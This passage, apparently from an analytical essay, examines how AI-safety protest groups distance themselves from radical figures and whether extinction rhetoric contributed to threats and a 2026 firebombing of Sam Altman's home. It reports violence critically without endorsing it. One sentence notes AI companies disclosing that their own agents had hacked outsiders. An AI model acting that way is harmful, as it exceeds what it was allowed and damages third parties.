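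There are too few officials and company staff for that design. With 100 aides in each group, researchers could reliably detect only effects about three times as large. They could instead show each aide invented meeting requests that vary the organisation's methods, funders and links to protesters, and ask which the aide would accept. Three hundred aides with eight requests each would provide 2,400 decisions. Recruiting such people is realistic, given that Wouters and Walgrave's *Demonstrating power* (2017), which Simpson and colleagues cite, is about how protest persuades elected representatives.

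A survey of AI company staff would need to ask about cooperation instead. Researchers could describe an outside evaluator who asks for early access to a model, vary whether the description mentions a protest outside the company's office that week, and ask employees whether they would argue for granting access. They should promise anonymity and run the survey without the employer's involvement, since employees who think a manager might see their answers have a reason to sound offended or unmoved by the protest.

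## Public distancing statements

If moderate groups benefit from contrast with radical ones only when people can tell them apart, they have a reason to point out the difference themselves. They do this through distancing statements, in which they publicly declare that they have no connection, or no longer have one, to someone else in the same cause. One statement may combine several acts that give outsiders different information and have different downsides.

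| Act | What an outsider learns | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Condemning a deed | The organisation thinks the deed was wrong | Very little, though people may expect a comment on the next one too |
| Disowning a person | The person does not speak for the organisation | The person's goodwill, and an injustice if the reports were wrong |
| Expelling a member | The person did belong, and the organisation enforced its rules | The member's work and followers, and any influence over what they do next |
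| Declaring different aims or methods | What the organisation will and won't do | Freedom to change tactics later, and some allies |

Condemning an attack is easy, so it is weak evidence of what a group believes. Suppose a legislator's aide thinks a group is equally likely to reject violence or to quietly tolerate it. If 95% of groups that reject violence would condemn an attack, but so would 80% of groups that tolerate it, a condemnation should raise the aide's confidence that the group rejects violence from 50% to only 54%, while silence should lower it to 20%. Groups therefore have good reason to condemn attacks quickly, even though they should expect little credit for it. Expelling a member for threatening violence is stronger evidence. If 80% of groups that reject violence would expel the member, compared with 10% of groups that tolerate it, an expulsion should raise the aide's confidence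 from 50% to 89%.

### The Center for AI Safety and John Sherman

The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to be its national spokesperson because he was blunt. Its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, described him as an award-winning journalist whose podcast on AI risk had gained over 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months. Sherman said in the announcement that it was "time to get loud", and that extinction meant the slaughter of "everyone you know and love".

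Sherman's appointment lasted a little over two weeks. According to Transformer, clips surfaced from his podcast in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to go to the companies' labs and burn them to the ground. The center parted ways with him and announced that the "connotation of statements like this" did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that once the public finds out companies are risking people's lives for AI, the reasonable reaction is to shut it down.

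Sherman may well have meant that, but he did not say it. Some of his defenders treated the remark as a forecast of how an informed public would behave, but "proper" expresses approval. The center's wording was also odd, because it objected to a connotation without saying whether the center thought Sherman wanted anyone to burn anything. Perhaps the center believed his explanation but did not want a spokesperson who would have to keep repeating it in interviews.

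In *dirk's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, people argued about whether the center had behaved well. The user dirk called the dismissal a surrender to a pressure campaign, and thought it was also bad public relations because it implied that the campaigners had a point. Another user compared Sherman to someone who campaigns against nuclear weapons and says that, if one must go off by accident, they hope the explosion is small. A hostile editor could cut that remark to make the campaigner appear to wish for a nuclear explosion.

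Another user understood why the center might care about its image. The user thought it was one of perhaps two organisations that pushed for AI legislation, spoke openly about existential risk and still looked respectable enough for large donors. But after rereading the announcement, the user concluded that the center had either given in to pressure or not known what its new spokesperson was like, and that neither reflected well on it.

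This criticism is fair. Sherman had made the remark to his podcast audience, and the podcast was a main reason for hiring him. Only the number of people who had noticed the remark changed during those two weeks, which suggests that the center was at least partly managing its image. It also had a better reason to act, since people take a national spokesperson's words as the organisation's own. Keeping him would have meant either defending the remark or constantly correcting it.

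Commenters in the thread also disagreed about whether Sherman's words amounted to incitement. One said that they came "perilously close" to it, and that public speakers are responsible for how troubled listeners may hear them. Another answered that incitement under American law requires a call for violence in the near future, which Sherman had not made. That legal standard limits what the state may punish, but an organisation can still decide that a lawful remark disqualifies someone from speaking for it.

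One participant thought people needed to say the kind of things Sherman had said, but perhaps at a different organisation. In November 2025 Sherman launched a group to talk to the general public about extinction risk, so although the center had protected itself, the field still had the same spokesman. By the following spring, Transformer was interviewing him as a leading advocate of a broader movement and noting that his descriptions of AI were still hyperbolic.

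### The OpenAI lockdown

Matthew Hall, the newly elected leader of Stop AI, said that an argument about the wording for a demonstration broke up a planning meeting on Sunday 16 November. He said that Sam Kirchner, the group's co-founder, came to him that evening demanding the group's money, and punched him several times in the head when Hall refused. By Hall's account, Kirchner apologised the next day but said he had given up on nonviolence.

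Early on Friday 21 November, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. Just before 11 a.m., San Francisco police received a call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices, and that afternoon OpenAI told its staff there to stay inside. According to WIRED, an internal message described a man "from StopAI" who had expressed interest in physically harming employees. OpenAI evidently still identified Kirchner with the group despite his resignation. A senior member of the security team said there was no sign of an active threat, and the company told staff to remove their badges when they left.

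The next day Stop AI issued a statement that included all four kinds of distancing. The group condemned the assault, disavowed Kirchner's actions, announced that it had expelled him and declared its commitment to nonviolence. It also warned that it had blocked his access to its funds, told the police and the companies' security teams that he might be dangerous, and found his home unlocked and empty. It said it knew of no specific threat, and that as recently as Thursday evening it had not believed he had a weapon or could get one.

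The statement ended with a message to Kirchner that the group cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he had not "yet crossed a line you can't come back from", followed by a slogan about never pausing and being sure to win. A forum commenter thought the slogan was really inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared violence, and said that Kirchner's time in AI activism had to be over. Another replied that Stop AI presumably meant he had not yet really harmed anybody, although by its own account he had assaulted a member. If Kirchner was reading the statement, being told he could still turn back might have helped to stop him, but the slogan could only make the group look as if it was still campaigning.

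In its own statement, PauseAI US condemned violence and threats "categorically" and said that Stop AI was a completely separate organisation with which it had never worked. It also described precautions that outsiders could check: volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law, organisers vet protest signs and reject some, such as those showing blood, and one volunteer keeps the pavement clear. PauseAI US disclosed that Kirchner had organised protests under the name No AGI before Stop AI existed, and that it had held one with him outside OpenAI on 12 February 2024.

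Stop AI was less forthcoming. It called Kirchner "one of our members" without mentioning that he had helped found the group, so anyone who knew nothing else about him would have thought the trouble came from a peripheral member.

### What has since come out about Kirchner

Little about the incident is public, and some accounts go further than Stop AI did. The group wrote that Kirchner attacked someone who refused him access to funds, and that his behaviour made the victim fear he might get a weapon. City Journal wrote that he attacked a member who would not let him buy a weapon with the group's money. Transformer's guide to the protest groups similarly described a member stopping him from trying to buy weapons. Both accounts describe an attempt to buy weapons, whereas Stop AI mentioned only the victim's fear that he might get one.

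City Journal also described it as unclear whether the emergency call concerned Kirchner, but it probably did. WIRED withheld the suspect's name, but reported that a police recording included it and that the man had announced his departure from Stop AI hours before. On the recording, police said he might have bought weapons and meant to target more OpenAI sites. Goldman reported that callers told police he had threatened to "murder people" at several offices. None of these reports quotes a threat from Kirchner himself or shows that he had a weapon.

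He was still missing in April 2026. In *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה*, an article published on the Israeli news site ynet that July, קאהאן (2026) described his disappearance as unexplained and presented it as a sign that opponents of AI were becoming more extreme. He has become a standard example of the movement's dangers, although he is not known to have attacked anyone at OpenAI and has never given his side.

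The affair also hurt Stop AI in practical ways. Three weeks earlier, its legal team had served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage, the group's biggest publicity success. According to SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*, members said the subpoena lapsed because Kirchner missed the court date where it was to be discussed. By then, Hall was spending his days searching the Bay Area for Kirchner, afraid that Kirchner might hurt others or come to harm.

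### The expulsions

Elmore and her organisation have given two accounts of the split with Stop AI's founders. In November 2025 the organisation said that they set up Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders would not allow illegal action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. In April 2026, after the attack on Altman's home, Elmore said that she had kicked them out. In Guido Reichstadter's account, given in UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), he met Kirchner through PauseAI and they bonded over the direct action it forbade. The three accounts agree on the cause of the dispute and could all be true, since people may already be planning to leave when they are expelled. But expelling the founders sounds more decisive than refusing to allow illegal action, and Elmore spoke of expulsion when she most needed to show distance from them.

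In April 2026, days after a firebombing, Stop AI posted that it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025. This matches its 2025 statement about Kirchner. Goldman reports no reason for the removal of Reichstadter, whose record consists of blockades and a hunger strike, not violence. Naming the two men together could lead readers to suppose that the group removed them for similar conduct.

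Both cases also show that an organisation loses influence over the people it expels. PauseAI's rules could restrain Kirchner only while he wanted to stay. Once outside, he and Reichstadter were free to do what it had forbidden. Elmore still had reason to expel them, because PauseAI could hardly claim to be law-abiding while its organisers chained themselves to doors.

### Where each group draws the line

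Almost every group has distanced itself from people it considers less respectable, though insiders sometimes talk as if the only divide were between respectable people and activists. The Center for AI Safety excluded a spokesman for what he said. PauseAI US excludes people who break the law. Stop AI accepts law-breaking but excluded Kirchner for violence. PauseAI US would have excluded Wynd Kaufmyn, a core organiser of Stop AI who, according to International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026), went to jail in 2026 for locking OpenAI's doors.

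In a 2024 press release, Kirchner himself had said that PauseAI might look radical to people who work in AI, but that neither PauseAI nor a complete end to AGI development was radical to the general public. He was right that technologists and the public judge from different starting points, but he offered no evidence of what the public considers radical.

Groups that distance themselves from each other in public statements have still appeared at the same protest. Elmore and Nate Soares both spoke at Stop the AI Race's San Francisco protest in March 2026, and Stop AI also took part, its co-leader Valerie Sizemore told Goldman. Elmore's claim not to work with Stop AI can still be true, because a third group organised the event, but a passer-by could not have known that some of the participants had publicly disowned others. Pho, writing in December about the hunger strike outside Anthropic,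 found that AI safety advocates were still much less willing to take drastic measures than the urgency of their warnings would suggest, so groups will probably continue to differ over which activists and tactics to disown.

### Whether a disavowal advertises the link

A distancing statement has to mention the connection it denies. People who already believed in the connection may learn that they were wrong, while others hear of it for the first time. Suppose a statement reaches 1,000 people, of whom 600 already confuse two groups. If it corrects half of them and confuses a tenth of the rest, 300 people stop making the mistake and 40 start. If only 50 people were confused beforehand, the same statement corrects 25 and confuses 95. An organisation should find out whether anyone believes in the connection before denying it.

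PauseAI US had good reason to make the statement, because WIRED's report on the lockdown had already listed Pause AI next to Stop AI among the groups that demonstrated outside AI companies. The statement did some good, since Transformer's guide quoted it within a week when explaining how the groups differed. The guide also mentioned the joint protest of 2024, so disclosing it did slight harm, but a reporter who discovered the protest later would have had a much more damaging story about an organisation hiding its past.

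Stop AI's statement did publicize a link to Kirchner. As Techdirt pointed out, WIRED had not named him, and Stop AI's account then did. Reporters would very likely have found his name soon, given his post and the police recording. Naming him also mattered more than the group's reputation, because people who might be in danger needed to know whom to look out for.

There is little sign that these statements changed how the wider public sees the movement. Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal article that covers a leader of sit-ins at OpenAI, shots fired at an Indianapolis councilman's home and the attack on Altman's home together. In the comments, a reader regretted that the suspect in the Altman case had no legal defense fund, and suggested that "the nonviolent type" could give money to Stop AI and PauseAI instead.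 The reader understood that both groups reject violence, but still saw them as a gentler part of the attacker's cause. This is one anonymous comment, but it illustrates how people can learn from a disavowal what a group does without changing their minds about which side it is on. Researchers could measure this by showing people the same news report with and without the disavowal, but nobody appears to have done so.

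### Disowning a tactic while benefiting from it

A LessWrong commenter once proposed that AI safety should have both a respectable side and a fringe which that side disowns. The commenter thought PauseAI was mistaken, because a pause might push researchers towards more efficient algorithms, and intended to belong to what they called the sensible movement. They wanted that movement to keep its distance from activists, but did not want the activists to stop. They argued that every successful nonviolent campaign had a disavowed fringe. In their account, Gandhi and Martin Luther King could offer the authorities a choice between dealing with peaceful protesters and seeing more of them join people who were ready to destroy things. They thought officials could safely ignore a peaceful movement with no such fringe.

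Someone replied that King had endorsed direct action by name. In his letter from Birmingham jail, he defended illegal marches and sit-ins as a way to create a crisis that would force the other side to negotiate. The commenter accepted this and redefined the fringe as only violent or destructive action. The correction weakens the proposal more than the commenter acknowledged, because King's methods were close to Stop AI's and PauseAI US would have had to expel him. This makes him a poor model for insiders who hope to stay respectable by keeping away from people who get arrested.

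The historical claim is also true of failed campaigns, which had disavowed fringes too, because large movements nearly always attract some people who favour violence. To show that the fringe helped, one would have to find that campaigns with a fringe won more often than similar campaigns without one. The experiments on protest found at best a small gain for moderate groups.

A group can benefit from something it opposes without being dishonest. A shopkeeper who sells more locks after a burglary has not approved of burglary. The proposal differs because its author wants the fringe to continue, and someone who wants that cannot sincerely disavow it. One test of sincerity is what a group does when it could prevent the act. Stop AI cut off Kirchner's money and called the police. A group that condemned sabotage in public but was privately glad to have saboteurs around would be misleading the officials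 it negotiated with. If they found out, they would have good reason to treat the group as part of the threat.

### When distancing is owed

An organisation owes the public a correction when people hold a false belief about it that affects a decision, and it is in the best position to correct them. PauseAI US met that standard in November 2025, because companies and police needed to know which group the man had belonged to. An organisation that has vouched for someone also owes an explanation when it withdraws its support. The Center for AI Safety had told the public to listen to Sherman, so it could not have removed him from its website without explanation.

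An honest distancing statement specifies what the speaker rejects and discloses past connections. Stop AI's statement fell short because it called Kirchner "one of our members" and omitted his closest connection to the group. An insider who responded to Kirchner by denouncing pause activists in general would be equally misleading, because PauseAI US had refused to let him break the law long before he alarmed anyone at OpenAI.

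Most insiders have no ties to activist groups to renounce. A policy analyst who has never worked with Stop AI deceives nobody by not mentioning it, and can tell an aide who asks that the analyst's institute and Stop AI are unrelated. But if the institute shares a major funder with PauseAI and the aide asks about PauseAI, "unrelated" would be false, and the analyst should mention the funder before explaining how the two organisations differ.

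## Whether alarming language is to blame for violence

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, setting fire to a gate but injuring nobody. A few hours later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), federal officials allege that he was carrying a document in which he wrote that he planned to kill Altman, referred to humanity's "impending extinction" and appeared to list other AI executives. Until then, people who feared that talk of extinction would lead to violence could cite only examples such as Kirchner's alleged threats and Sherman's remark about burning down labs.

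### The suspect and the groups

PauseAI and Stop AI both deny that Moreno-Gama was ever a member. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence*, PauseAI said he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had no role in the group and attended no events. Moderators once warned him about an ambiguous message and banned him after the attack. One moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when the group realised investigators might need them.

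Goldman reported that one of his messages, from December 2025, read "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act". Stop AI said he had also joined its public forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting.

The investor Garry Tan nevertheless called him a "PauseAI member" in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*. Discord calls everyone who joins a server a member, which may explain the phrase, but most readers would think he belonged to the organisation. He posted fewer than two messages a month on a server anyone could join, so his connection to the group was slight.

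He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and also faces federal charges. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 8 July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, but the defence was not asking for it. No court had yet tested the evidence, and the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

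Police also looked into whether he had help. In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that they were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, but if he did have an accomplice, PauseAI was wrong to call him a "lone individual".

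Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, an article in a partisan newsletter, blamed the movement's followers for the firebomb and for a shooting near Altman's home two days later. But Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the shooting was aimed at Altman. Transformer reported that police arrested two people over the shooting but released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

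The argument that followed mixed up three claims: that talk of extinction caused the attack, that the people who talk this way are responsible for it, and that the attack will hurt their movement. One of these can be true while another is false. For example, a newspaper's accurate report of a crime may inspire a copycat without making the reporter responsible for the second crime, and a group can lose support over an attack it did not cause.

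### Whether talk of extinction caused the attack

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, read some of the suspect's Discord posts and concluded that rhetoric about existential risk had shaped a long process of radicalisation. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) quotes her and two others who took a similar view. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the ideas of "the Doomers" have consequences. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack "the logical outcome" of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

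Transformer suggested that, to a radicalised young man who believes superintelligent AI will kill everyone, burning down a chief executive's house could look like the lesser evil, much as some people would steer a runaway trolley towards one person to save several others. But this reasoning also requires him to believe that the attack would prevent the catastrophe. OpenAI has a board, thousands of employees and several rivals, so it would carry on without Altman.

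One advocate of AI safety, writing on LessWrong after the attack, argued that violence would make the danger worse because it would discredit the movement, give governments an excuse to suppress dissent and turn AI into a national security matter, which would make public oversight and international cooperation harder. So a person can believe the book and still have strong reasons not to attack anyone. However, a frightened person might not think that far ahead, and the argument is not evidence of what the attacker was thinking.

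His writings are better evidence. If they are authentic, fear of extinction was his justification and the reason he chose his target. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) reports that he had also told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably end the human race.

It is harder to show that he would have been peaceful if he had never heard of the risk. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) reports that he took inspiration from Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, and had talked about "Luigi'ing" AI executives months earlier. If so, he got the idea of attacking an executive from a case unrelated to AI.

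Mental illness may also have mattered more than anything he read. His lawyers have an interest in saying so, and Courthouse News reported that a prosecutor complained of receiving a mostly redacted doctor's report. The lawyers say he began seeing a psychiatrist in February 2026, two months after the message about midnight. But people are often ill for some time before they see a doctor, so the dates don't show whether the illness or the message came first.

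Not all the alarming language came from activists. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion article critical of such language, says that his manifesto cites Amodei as predicting that extremely powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 and estimating a 25 per cent chance that things will go "really, really badly". If that is accurate, he would have found some of his material in the public statements of an AI company's chief executive even if PauseAI had never existed.

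Altman instead wondered whether a New Yorker article he called "incendiary" had contributed to the attack. The article raised doubts about his honesty and character, and was not a warning about extinction.

Activists often point out, correctly, that millions of people have heard the warnings and almost none have become violent. This does not refute Weiss-Blatt, because the warnings could still cause most of the attacks that do occur. Suppose 5 million people take the warnings seriously, and this raises each person's chance of attacking an AI executive in a given year from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 5 million. The expected number of attacks rises from 0.05 a year to 1, so the warnings account for 95% of them, although 4,999,999 of the 5 million people hurt nobody. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Nobody can tell from a single attack whether the warnings multiplied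 the risk by twenty or left it unchanged.

### Evidence from other movements

Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that people who expect an apocalypse accept more risk and become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. She compares talk of AI doom with the Islamic State's belief in the end of days, and with far-right "accelerationists", who use violence to hasten the collapse of society. She also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence to stop it. She doesn't say that anyone died in an attempt to stop AI, so the group is weaker evidence for her argument than the six deaths make it seem.

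Her own figures also show that such beliefs predict violence only weakly. In a 2022 poll, nearly 40% of Americans said they believed they were living in the end times. That would be around 100 million adults, nearly all of whom commit no violence in a given year.

Transformer drew the opposite lesson from the climate movement. It argued that if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people, one might expect decades of them to have provoked violence against oil executives, but they have not. The article cites no study for this. The advocate on LessWrong agreed that environmentalists have mostly attacked property, but recalled that some had injured people by spiking trees. The advocate also cited abortion clinic bombings as a counter-example to the view that ideology alone rarely makes a movement violent.

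| Movement | What followers believe is at stake | Do its leaders call for violence? | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | The end of days | Yes | Mass killing |
| Far-right accelerationists | The survival of their race or nation | Yes | Attacks on people and infrastructure |
| Anarchist anti-technology cells | Freedom from surveillance, and the natural world | Yes | Mostly sabotage |
| Opponents of abortion | The lives of unborn children | Mostly no | Clinic bombings by a few |
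| Climate movement | Environmental catastrophe | Mostly no | Little, mostly against property |

All five movements believe a great deal is at stake, but violence is most common in those whose leaders approve of it. This pattern favours PauseAI, whose leaders forbid violence. The anti-abortion movement is the most worrying precedent, because most of its organisations were peaceful and a few people still bombed clinics to prevent what they considered murder. But writers on each side picked these cases to make a point, and a fair test would also include many movements that have been forgotten because nothing happened.

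Violence against technology also has a long history unrelated to PauseAI. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes the Vulkangruppe, a German anarchist network that has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011. In January 2026 it cut off power to 45,000 homes in Berlin, citing AI's demand for electricity. Other cells have given surveillance or the arms trade as their reason. Lubrano does list "apocalyptic urgency" among the marks of anti-technology extremism, which partly supports Weiss-Blatt, but the apocalypse is usually ecological or political.

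Experts disagree about whether such violence is increasing. In April, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported no clear trend of AI-related violence, while Lubrano and Abrams describe an escalation. Lubrano also says that no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks exists, so it is hard to be confident of any trend, including the one he describes.

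### Whether the speakers are responsible

Wright thinks people are not morally responsible when their words inspire an act they neither support nor meant to encourage, and that holding them legally responsible would threaten liberal democracy. But he considers it legitimate to argue that certain speech makes violence more likely, because conscientious speakers can then choose their words better. He adds that some lawful speech still deserves moral condemnation.

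Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on the dangers of advanced AI, took a similar position. He told The Washington Post that it was inappropriate to blame the AI safety community for the attack. But he said people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme acts, so preventing radicalisation has to be a continuous effort. This is a sensible position for an insider, since it gives campaigners something to do without asking them to accept blame for the attack.

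Many people answered Lehane and Krishnan by pointing out that AI executives also talk about catastrophe. Altman told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and Gizmodo complained that the executives who had spread these warnings, partly as a sales tactic, were now telling others to calm down. This reply exposes a double standard, but it doesn't clear the activists, because if warnings of extinction are irresponsible, they are irresponsible no matter who makes them.

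Whether alarming claims are irresponsible depends partly on whether they are true. If a doctor warns a town about a contaminated well and a resident attacks the well's owner, most people would not wish the doctor had kept quiet. They might feel differently if the doctor had exaggerated the danger or called the owner a murderer. Calling someone a murderer gives listeners a person to hate rather than a danger to stop. The protester from Stop AI who called a conference speaker a murderer therefore took a much greater risk with other people's safety than Miller did when he estimated the chance of extinction.

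Weiss-Blatt blurs this difference. She concedes that Elmore has "never" advocated violence, but objects that Elmore raises "the stakes about doom". In a 2024 documentary she cites, Elmore holds a sign reading "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI". The statement is much stronger than the evidence supports, but it contains no accusation. The documentary's title, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, resembles the suspect's message about midnight, but the image is common and he could have got it elsewhere.

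She has a stronger example in Kirchner. Her Techdirt article on the November 2025 lockdown, *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, reports that he had said, in effect, that almost anything he did was justifiable because he believed OpenAI was going to "kill everyone and every living thing on earth". He had drawn the conclusion that critics fear. When a campaign leader talks like that, colleagues have good reason to challenge him at once, and they share some of the blame if they say nothing.

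Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME is a harder case because it called for governments to be ready to use force to uphold restrictions on AI. The advocate on LessWrong defended this by arguing that governments, unlike private citizens, may legitimately use force to keep everyone alive. The distinction is sound, and most laws depend on it, but a speaker who relies on it should state it explicitly every time.

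The same advocate wrote that AI poses unacceptable risks to everyone and that this was "simply a fact". A reader replied that people with dangerous ideologies also regard their core beliefs as facts, and that a movement isn't safe merely because it is right. The reader did not think people who want a pause had a dangerous ideology, but called the post a "warning shot" about defending them with glib arguments. The criticism is fair. Admitting uncertainty is good practice, and it also makes it harder for a listener to feel certain enough to hurt someone.

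### Whether organising prevents violence

PauseAI argues that it makes violence less likely. It says in its statement that without a peaceful movement, desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that the group's nonviolent organising had become more important since the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Weiss-Blatt thinks the groups have the opposite effect, because young, anxious people looking for a purpose can become radicalised even if nobody calls for violence.

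The suspect's history doesn't show whether PauseAI or its critics are right. He found both groups, and neither turned him into an activist. PauseAI can say that he never took part in the peaceful work that might have helped him, and critics can reply that he spent two years on its server without being drawn into that work. According to Newsday, however, his lawyer told reporters that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI. If that is true, he had some peaceful way to advocate, and it did not prevent whatever happened next.

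Kirchner is a clearer counter-example, because he helped found a group committed to nonviolence and, by Hall's account, gave up on nonviolence anyway. But his colleagues noticed and warned the police and the companies, and the advocate who wrote on LessWrong also phoned companies' security teams. An isolated man has no colleagues who could do this. Stop AI missed a similar opportunity in its exchange with Moreno-Gama. Threatening to ban him kept talk of violence off the forum, but a moderator who had asked why he wanted to know might have learned something worth reporting.

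Both theories could be right. If a campaign triples the number of people who live in fear of extinction, taking part would have to cut their average risk of turning violent by two-thirds to cancel out the increase in numbers. But if the fear comes mainly from other sources, any reduction in that risk is a gain. In 2023, activists could be held responsible for a fair share of the public's alarm. By the autumn of 2026, when AI companies were disclosing that their own agents had hacked outsiders, much of it clearly came from the news.

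The 2025 protests against Tesla suggest that giving people a lawful way to protest won't keep all of them from violence. While the Tesla Takedown movement demonstrated against Elon Musk's role in the US government, anarchists attacked Tesla dealerships in several European cities. According to Lubrano, they were responding to a call on anarchist blogs. The lawful movement neither recruited these people nor gave them a reason to stop, and the overlap made it harder for outsiders to tell the protesters from the attackers.

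Lubrano puts more weight on how those in power respond. He told Goldman that the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their concerns. He wants companies and governments to talk to campaigners, because treating them as extremists would seem to confirm what real extremists say about surveillance and oppression. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise describes PauseAI and Stop AI as expressions of genuine public concern.

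Abrams had made a related argument two weeks before her article on rhetoric, in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (2026). She wrote that when government ignores people, violence can seem to some of them like the only answer. She drew on Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence, who describes an "accountability gap" in which it is hard to say who is to blame when an algorithm does harm. Lubrano thinks this gap directs people's anger towards visible individuals such as chief executives.

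Wright applied the same idea to Altman's attacker. He saw no reason to give Yudkowsky's arguments more weight in explaining the attack than the perception that rich men were keeping those arguments out of politics, and noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $50 million to Leading the Future. This is as speculative as blaming the book, since neither Wright nor Krishnan knows what the attacker was thinking, but Wright admits that he is guessing.

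### What the attack cost the cause

Some of the damage was immediate. When Elmore landed in Washington to prepare for her group's demonstration and meetings in Congress, reporters were asking her about a man who had attacked Altman's house. She felt "really smeared". Many readers of the business press probably first heard of PauseAI that week, in articles about a firebombing. Sizemore said some members of Stop AI were anxious about becoming associated with the attack.

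San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, also criticised "incendiary rhetoric" about AI at a press conference about the charges. In June, Abrams wrote that law enforcement had begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a potential threat to national security. These opponents mostly complain about noise and electricity bills. Four days before the attack on Altman, however, someone had fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre, and left a note reading "No data centers". That shooting is a more obvious explanation for the monitoring than the attack on Altman.

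PauseAI US went ahead with its demonstration and its meetings in Congress that month. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published after the attack, reported that the Future of Life Institute had funded 30 projects to produce media about AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month on such work. The institute is PauseAI's largest funder, so at least one important donor still supported warning the public.

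Insiders had feared that violence would disgust the public and turn people against the cause. People in AI safety rushed to condemn the attack, but Transformer found Instagram users asking how to contribute to bail. These comments come only from people who chose to post, so they don't show what most people thought. They do suggest that much of the enthusiasm for attacking AI executives comes from anger at billionaires rather than fear of extinction. Even so, AI safety lobbyists may now have to explain this support for the attack to Senate staff.

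Protesting more politely would have done little to spare activists the blame. Krishnan criticized the title of a book by two people who run a research institute. The political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology call the whole AI safety community "doomers", including people who have never protested. To escape the accusation, insiders and Amodei would also have to stop talking about extinction.

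## The activists' counter-charge: what restraint costs

Insiders who ask for restraint are thinking of what they might lose from a protest. Activists reply that restraint also loses time and trust, and that the people who recommend it seldom take this into account.

Elmore made the general case in a 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, while raising money for her own salary as a campaigner. She thought AI safety had specialised in the inside game, talking to a few experts and officials, for a reason that no longer applied. Before ChatGPT, most people dismissed the danger as science fiction, so no other approach was likely to succeed. In an August 2023 poll she cited, 76% of American adults worried about extinction from machine intelligence and 82% wanted to go slowly. She concluded that the field was now using only half the available methods.

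Elmore's main claim is that insiders get better terms when outside pressure makes it harder for companies to refuse. Her example comes from animal welfare, her previous field. The Humane League negotiates welfare commitments with food companies and also holds protests, while the more radical Direct Action Everywhere may break into a farm at night and film the animals. A company facing both groups has more reason to sign a modest commitment. Elmore applied the same reasoning to the Alignment Research Center, which tested AI models and had to worry about losing access to them. With enough public pressure, she wrote, companies might beg the center to evaluate their work. The nearest thing to a test of her claim is PauseAI UK's letter to Google DeepMind. The company cooperated more with government testers afterward, though perhaps not because of the letter.

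Elmore also argued that which policies seem realistic depends partly on what the public asks for. She expected a loud demand for a pause to shift the range of policies people take seriously, called the Overton window, so that licensing would look moderate and companies would have to prove their products safe. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a later forum essay, argues that the window must move further, until a pause itself is politically plausible. The experiments by Simpson and colleagues give this idea little support, since a radical group's demands barely affected how people saw a moderate one. But the experiments measured support for groups, not which laws seemed possible, and a legislator who privately agrees with a proposal may still want public backing before she acts on it.

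Elmore's historical examples include votes for women, Prohibition and the campaign against drunk driving. All of these campaigns succeeded, so they can't show how often advocacy works. She admitted that causation is hard to prove in such cases, and thought that even a small chance of success would justify the effort. She also described how advocacy could backfire badly. If Donald Trump said he wanted to "Pause AI", the phrase would become useless overnight and his opponents might start to favour faster development. She expected AI to become a partisan subject whatever campaigners did, so she thought insiders were choosing between two risky courses. Giving every cautious colleague a veto is also risky, because vetoes block helpful protests along with harmful ones.

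### Jobs, investments and friendships

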